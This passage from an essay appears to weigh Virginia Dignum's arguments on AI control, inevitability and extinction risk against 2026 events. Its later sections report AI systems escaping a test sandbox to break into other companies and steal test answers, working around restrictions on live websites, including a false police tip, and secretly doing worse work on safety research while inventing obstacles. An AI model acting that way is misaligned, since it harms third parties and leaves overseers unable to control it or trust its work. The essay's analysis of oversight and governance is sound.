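The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October, is better evidence of creativity. It implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving a huge class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the AI's proof uses a completely new construction.

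In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. The problems were unpublished, so it could not have repeated solutions from its training data. The researchers first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

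So complex reasoning and relating concepts are no longer limits of AI, at least in mathematics and physics. Mathematical creativity is no longer a limit either, if it means inventing something new that solves a hard problem. These parts of the book were out of date less than eight months after publication. Somebody could still call the new construction a recombination of learned patterns, but that description would also fit much of what mathematicians do.

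These results don't settle whether the systems understand what they prove. An interviewee in Nautilus' *AI Has Already Run Us Over the Cliff* points out that there is no widely agreed definition of understanding, even for ordinary cases such as knowing how an engine works. A proof is no evidence of feeling and little evidence of moral judgment, since a computer can check a proof but has no comparable way to check which of two families should get a flat.

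AI's mathematical ability also does not determine who benefits from it. An organisation that can set 10,000 agents to work on a problem has unusual power to choose which problems get solved, which fits Dignum's concern about concentration. But almost any university can afford a physics calculation that costs under $3. Which of these matters more will depend on prices, access and ownership.

The opening paradox has a further weakness. In the interview, Dignum half-jokingly defined AI as whatever AI cannot do yet, because chess programs and spam filters stopped counting as AI once they worked. Her list of distinctively human abilities could likewise shrink each time machines acquire one. No result could then refute the paradox, and it would not help anyone decide which tasks to keep for people. Her argument about responsibility is a firmer basis for that decision, because a housing office,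 for example, must answer to the families it turns down however capable its program is.

### The case against inevitability

In the Carnegie Council interview, Dignum rejected the idea that AI happens to people, like the weather. She said this feeling dominates public opinion and, most importantly, policymakers' thinking, so they try only to deal with the consequences. In her view, people created the story that AI is inevitable, and it serves those who profit from the race. A very small group makes the decisions, while everyone else feels unable to change them.

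She also argued that money governments and pension funds invest in AI cannot be invested in something else. She recalled Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, saying that the climate problem was too big for people to solve, so the only option was to invest massively in AI and let it find the answer. She also described a film clip in which OpenAI's Sam Altman says he tells investors that the company will build a powerful AI and then ask it how to earn their return. She thinks that in both cases people excuse themselves from working out what to do. She thinks they should first ask why they want AI for a given purpose, and whether slower development might serve them better.

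Dignum is right that no law of nature requires companies to build any particular model. But people can't always easily stop what they cause. They also cause climate change, which Dignum herself lists among the problems of coordination. A company that stops building large models may lose its customers to a rival, so its managers can see the danger and still carry on. Dignum did say that the most urgent questions need answers from international organisations, and that these were being left behind in the race. The coordination problem makes AI much harder to steer than she implies at the end of her book, where she writes that "the power to decide lies with us".

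### More than a tool

Tarnoff accepts that people make AI, but denies that this means they can understand or control it. An engineer can open up a car and see how it works. The makers of an LLM know its basic mechanism, but they can't say precisely why it gives a particular response. Dignum calls LLMs "a cognitive Frankenstein's monster" because they stitch together fragments of language without understanding them. Tarnoff replies that the monster in Mary Shelley's novel does think, feel and scheme. He keeps the comparison because he sees both the monster and an LLM as wholly man-made and yet somehow otherworldly. He describes an LLM as "an alien of human ancestry".

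He also finds Dignum's opposition between humans and machines too sharp, since LLMs consist of human culture processed in a way unlike any human brain's. The word "alien", applied to LLMs, can refer to several different properties, as *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes. A system may work very differently from a brain and still be easy to control, as a pocket calculator is. Tarnoff's case depends more on the unpredictability of LLMs than on their strangeness.

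Control becomes harder still once a system acts. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi. The passenger names a destination and the car chooses how to get there, including split-second decisions that leave no time to consult anybody. A taxi that needed instructions for every turn would be useless, so some loss of control is part of the service. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that risks to people rise as users cede more control. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree, which is more accurate than calling AI either a tool or an independent force.

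Dignum's 2022 paper already contains this difficulty. She writes that AI "affects and changes our world, which in turn changes us", and that current approaches to AI strengthen existing power structures, but a few pages later she calls AI a tool that its owners or users fully control. Suppose a housing office has let a program allocate its flats for ten years. The clerks who could do it by hand have retired, and the office has reorganised its records around the software. The office still owns the program and must answer for it, but can no longer easily switch it off. Her relational view explains this loss of control well, but her description of AI as a tool leaves it out. The same problem recurs in the book, where she writes, "Since we build it, we control and are responsible for its trajectory".

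The best reply to Tarnoff comes from the 2025 paper, in which the Dignums concede much of what he says. They write that agents based on LLMs can do "very unexpected and harmful things" and that nobody can guarantee their behaviour. An agent asked to book a meeting with someone who is busy might book one with another person instead of trying a different day. If other agents then act on the mistake, the user may notice it only many steps later and have to work out which actions to undo.

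They propose putting a traditional agent in charge, with explicit beliefs, goals and commitments that people can inspect. That agent would give the LLM limited practical tasks and check the results. Norms, roles and strict forms of communication would govern how agents deal with one another. For example, an agent asking a host's agent when a guest will arrive could permit that agent to look up the time, but not to contact the guest and reveal who is asking. On this account, unpredictability comes from a design that companies have chosen, and they could choose another.

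This answers the claim that AI as such must escape control, but it sacrifices some ability. The Dignums describe traditional agents as controllable but limited, and developers adopted LLMs largely because LLMs can handle situations nobody has specified. A supervising agent can check that a flight goes to the right city on the right day, but it would have more trouble checking whether a long policy report is fair, because somebody would first have to write down what fairness requires.

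Tarnoff's last objection is political. Dignum compares today's AI to a car without brakes or seatbelts and hopes that technologists, policymakers and communities will agree on safeguards. She adds that regulation would help innovation, just as good brakes let cars go faster. Tarnoff doubts that such harmony is possible with companies that are fighting EU regulators "tooth and nail", and sees no reason to help them make LLMs indispensable. He would restrict AI to certain spheres and functions.

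Dignum and Tarnoff are closer than the review suggests. In July, Dignum said that people's options start with not building a system at all, which allows for the kind of limits Tarnoff wants. According to Andrew Robinson's notice in *Nature*, quoted in Ingram Academic's *The AI Paradox*, she also argues that governments must scrutinise technology companies as rigorously as pharmaceutical ones. Drug companies need a regulator's approval to sell a new medicine, whether or not they agree with its judgment. A similar rule for AI would not depend on harmony, but governments would have to impose it on some of the richest companies in the world.

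## Dignum on pacing and extinction risk in 2026

In 2026, whether people control AI became front-page news, and Dignum joined the debate on her blog, Thinking in Public. In posts from February, July and September, she applied her book's argument to the fear that AI could end humanity.

### Fear and responsibility

Dignum posted *Fear, Futures, Responsibility* (2026) on 12 February to restate more carefully her negative reaction to an interview the historian Yuval Harari gave at Davos. She objects to "quasi-mythical" descriptions of AI because they influence policy and investment as well as public opinion. In her view, AI systems have no intentions, goals or agency, so people should ask who designs them, under which incentives and with what oversight.

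Dignum stresses the danger of over-trust, where organisations hand decisions to systems that cannot understand the social consequences or take responsibility for them. She blames this danger on the systems' lack of understanding, but it doesn't depend on that. Over-trust can grow as systems improve, because a clerk who has watched a program get 99 cases right is less likely to check the hundredth.

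She also argues that coordination, rather than superintelligence, is "our central challenge." She says talk of superintelligence draws attention away from bias, job losses and environmental harm, and can help powerful companies by giving them a reason to race ahead with less regulation.

### The pacing statement

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then improve faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

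Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the open letter's signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, this let people sign without agreeing on how serious the risks are or whether it was time to act.

More than 1,300 people had signed by 31 July, when Dignum replied with a post called *Pacing is not direction*. She thinks direction is missing, because a tool for slowing everyone down doesn't settle what companies should build, who should benefit or who decides. In her interview with the Carnegie Council the same month, she described the industry as rushing towards a point that nobody understands, "probably some kind of cliff", and slowing down would not help much if the industry kept heading there.

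The objection is fair, and at least one signatory, Laura Weidinger, had a similar concern. She commented in *Pacing the Frontier* that a mindless race, without assurances that the technology serves the public interest, hinders introducing AI intentionally. But choosing a direction takes time. The EU took more than three years to turn a draft AI Act into law, and then postponed part of it. If companies cannot slow down together, public bodies will keep writing rules for systems that the companies have already replaced.

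Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes competitive pressure, the kind of coordination problem Dignum had called central in February. But the statement fits poorly with her suggestion that fear of superintelligence helps the case for deregulation, since the signatories used that fear to ask for government action. Her suspicion about interests has more support, because Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, which means a company that may one day face this kind of intervention helped describe it.

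### Access, permission and control

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Will AI kill us all?* (Doyle, 2026) reports Coxon's warning that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent, but judged current models to be low-risk. Journalists from at least five countries asked Dignum about such warnings, and she compiled her answers on 12 September in *No, AI will not kill us all* (2026).

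Dignum starts with headlines that say AI "is taking control". To hack a computer, acquire resources or improve itself, an agent needs computing power, energy, money and access rights, all of which people grant. She therefore writes that agents "do not escape", and that a company that gives them broad permissions without oversight has failed at governance. An agent optimises for its goal, and does so blindly if nobody sets limits, much as King Midas got his wish for a golden touch and turned his food and family to gold. Limits need not hold back progress. For example, engineers can build a car that reaches 300 km/h even if the law limits it to 30 km/h outside a school.

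People don't necessarily control what they make possible, just as a dog's owner doesn't control every bite. They control an agent only if they can foresee roughly what it will do, notice when it does something else, and stop it in time. Dignum's argument establishes that people are responsible, which she holds anyway, but not that they have control. Their control depends on the agent and on how closely they watch it.

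The speed limit example has the same weakness. The limit works because drivers fear fines and because a car doesn't look for ways around it. It also exists because of what cars can do, and pedestrians don't need a 30 km/h limit.

### Agents outside their tests

Dignum writes that reported cases of models "scheming" or resisting shutdown come from constructed tests in which the behaviour is prompted. She adds that researchers see "a pattern in text, not a decision", and that in every case someone had first given the system computing power, energy, money and access to the internet.

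On 21 July, more than seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed a case that contradicts the last part of this. As Nolan reports, two of its models broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. According to Axios, they also got into a second company, Modal Labs. The case did begin in a constructed test, but the two companies were not part of it. Nobody had given the models internet access either; they got it through a previously unknown flaw. It makes little difference that a language model produces only text if other computers run that text as commands.

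The incident also supports Dignum's diagnosis that governance has failed. OpenAI chose to test the models' hacking abilities and built the enclosure that failed. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself days before OpenAI connected it with the tests, and by then had already reported it to the police. OpenAI's staff could still switch the system off, and later deactivated the unreleased model involved, but they had not foreseen what it would do and were slow to notice.

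In October Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website in Philadelphia. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is the kind of remedy Dignum recommends, since people had granted the access and could withdraw it. But the Midas story, in which Midas forgot to set a limit, doesn't fit because these models got around limits that were already in place.

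In November, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Withdrawing access would not have dealt with this problem. Staff first saw it in their own work, where the model abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles without being asked to. In a constructed test using matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16 per cent when it was presented as capabilities research. An earlier model showed almost no such gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

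None of this shows that the models are conscious or have a will of their own. Dignum is right that headlines about AI "taking control" suggest more than anyone knows. But a company can't hold its staff accountable for supervising work when its monitors miss most of the faults, as OpenAI's did here. Oversight of such systems is partly an unsolved technical problem, and her account barely allows for that.

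Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew a more alarming lesson from the Hugging Face case. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes him as worrying that a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. His forecast comes from someone with a large commercial interest in how people see AI. It is compatible with Dignum's reading, because a company that is slow to notice a small intrusion could also be slow to notice a large one.

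### Extinction percentages

Dignum objects to the extinction percentages quoted in the press. She argues that a probability estimate needs a model of the process, a reference class of similar events, and data to calibrate against. An insurer pricing fire cover for a house has all three, but she writes that none exists for extinction caused by AI. A figure of 10, 20 or 99 per cent is therefore a personal belief that nobody can check, usually from someone with a professional or commercial stake. She adds that experts are poorly calibrated about distant, unprecedented events even in better-defined fields.

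Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes a related complaint. He treats risk as the product of a hazard, the value exposed to it, and how vulnerable that value is to the hazard. In discussions of extinction, the hazard is "AI", a term he considers too vague to be useful. The outcome is also unclear, since it is not obvious what would be "similarly bad" to extinction.

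These are good reasons not to report a figure such as 10 per cent as if somebody had measured it, but they don't show that such figures are useless. People often have to act without observed frequencies, and a rough probability may be enough. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that costs 1,000. The safeguard is worth buying if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.2 per cent, since half of 0.2 per cent of 1,000 is 1. Someone who puts the probability at 10 per cent and someone who puts it at 99 per cent should both buy it, so their disagreement doesn't affect this decision.

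The sum does depend on the other numbers. Benthall objects that the value exposed could include every human life until the sun burns out. With a loss that large, almost any probability would justify almost any measure, including very harmful ones. Anyone who uses the arithmetic therefore has to say which event they mean, how a measure would prevent it and what its drawbacks would be.

Dignum's standard also counts against her own title. "No, AI will not kill us all" is a forecast, and she has no model, reference class or calibration data for it. If experts are poorly calibrated, that justifies wider uncertainty but gives no special support to a figure near zero. Dignum also concedes a good deal in the second half of the title, which says that "handing companies control without accountability might".

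She writes that there is "no empirical evidence of existential risk from AI". If this means that no such catastrophe has happened, it is weak evidence of safety. Anyone looking back will find that humanity has survived so far, however large the risk was. For a new technology, the lack of precedent mostly reflects how little time there has been for things to go wrong.

The point about stakes deserves weight, particularly because, as Benthall notes, the warnings came as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. But a stake can encourage or discourage such warnings, because a company may want its product to seem powerful and may also want customers and regulators to feel safe. Coxon gave the warning while leaving the job.

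In November the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman argued, based on forecasters' track records, for taking the danger seriously. This kind of argument partly answers Dignum's claim that nobody can check the beliefs. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time for the score to be useful, but it is possible to score the same people's predictions about the pace of AI progress and give more weight to those who did well. However, someone who correctly predicts how capable AI will become may still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

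### From nuclear war to paperclips

Dignum goes through the disaster scenarios and argues that the cause in each is a lack of accountability, not the system's capability. She argues that AI can contribute to a nuclear war only if a state builds automated systems into its warning or launch chain and removes the human decision. That would be a policy choice, and governments can agree not to make it. The argument is strong for machines that launch missiles, but "only" goes too far. Officials who still decide for themselves can act on false information, and after the Hugging Face case nobody should assume that a system will stay where its owners put it.

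She is more cautious about biological weapons. She accepts that the risk is real and that AI can lower the knowledge barrier, but a weapon also requires materials, synthesis, containment and a means of spreading it, and these steps are physical, regulated and detectable. She therefore sees a risk of people misusing a tool or carelessly granting rights to it. This is a sound case for controlling the physical steps, but capability also matters, because an equally careless company with a weaker model would not have lowered the barrier. A regulator can act on either carelessness or capability.

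Dignum writes that AI could enslave people by issuing threats only if it had its own goals and independent means to carry them out, and that no such entity exists. She considers it more realistic that a state or organisation would use AI to watch and coerce people. Existing kinds of machines are enough for that, and the danger deserves at least as much attention as she gives it.

An agent could do great harm without goals of its own. In Nick Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment, a machine is given the harmless goal of making paperclips and pursues it until it has turned everything within reach into paperclips. Dignum agrees that a goal without constraints is dangerous. She calls it a design failure that researchers on software agents have understood and addressed for thirty years, and mentions the workshops on agents and norms that her husband, Frank Dignum, started in 1996.

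That research mostly concerns agents whose goals and norms a programmer writes down. The agents companies now sell are built on large language models, and in 2025 the Dignums wrote that nobody can guarantee how these behave. Her field may have a solution for a type of agent the leading companies have chosen not to build. That supports her criticism of the companies, but it doesn't make their agents safer.

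Dignum thinks the realistic trigger is a legitimate task that runs out of control. Automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. She expects that unsupervised agents running a payment system, power grid or supply chain could fail in the same way. Many safety researchers have a similar worry, but they also consider agents that resist correction.

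### Robodebt and the Post Office

Dignum contrasts these scenarios with harms that software has already helped to cause. Besides the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, she cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent out hundreds of thousands of unlawful debt notices. The scheme spread a person's annual income evenly over every fortnight. For example, someone might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income while on benefits. Averaging gives $1,000 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden earnings and to owe money back. A Royal Commission found that the scheme had caused serious harm, including deaths.

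The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who run local branches, because faulty accounting software showed money missing. Nobody in charge was willing to question the software.

Neither system was intelligent in any sense. Robodebt's central error was a division calculation, and the Post Office used ordinary accounting software. This supports Dignum's view that the law should look at what happens to people, whether or not the software counts as AI. The cases prove that bad institutions can do great damage with simple software. Because the software was so simple, though, they can't show whether good institutions would be enough to control newer systems that find their way around restrictions.

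She also claims the "armageddon narrative" draws public attention away from these harms. That may be true, but she offers no evidence, and a government can investigate wrongful debts and test new models in the same year.

### Rules that both sides want

Dignum cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* to support her view that AI is not a different kind of thing. In November 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani set out a position close to hers on institutions. They argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of AI's effects, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. But they call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, though they don't assume this will end in superintelligence.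 Someone can therefore share Dignum's priorities without sharing her low opinion of what AI systems can do.

People who fear extinction also want some of the rules Dignum wants. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles Amodei proposed for legislation, which include compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators who work inside a company with access like its employees'. In September Dignum complained that companies go their own way with little concern for accountability while everyone applauds. Such evaluators would make it harder for companies to act this way, and at OpenAI they might have connected the intrusion at Hugging Face with the company's own tests sooner.

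Amodei's list also includes a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, which would require regulators to measure capability. Dignum's rules, however, would cover systems such as Robodebt, which an audit of the most advanced models would miss.

The remaining disagreement is about timing. In the cases Dignum cites, accountability came after the harm, through inquiries and the fall of a government. Nobody could hold an inquiry after human extinction, so the checks would have to come before a company trains or releases a system. Regulators would then have to judge how likely a disaster is without past cases to count.
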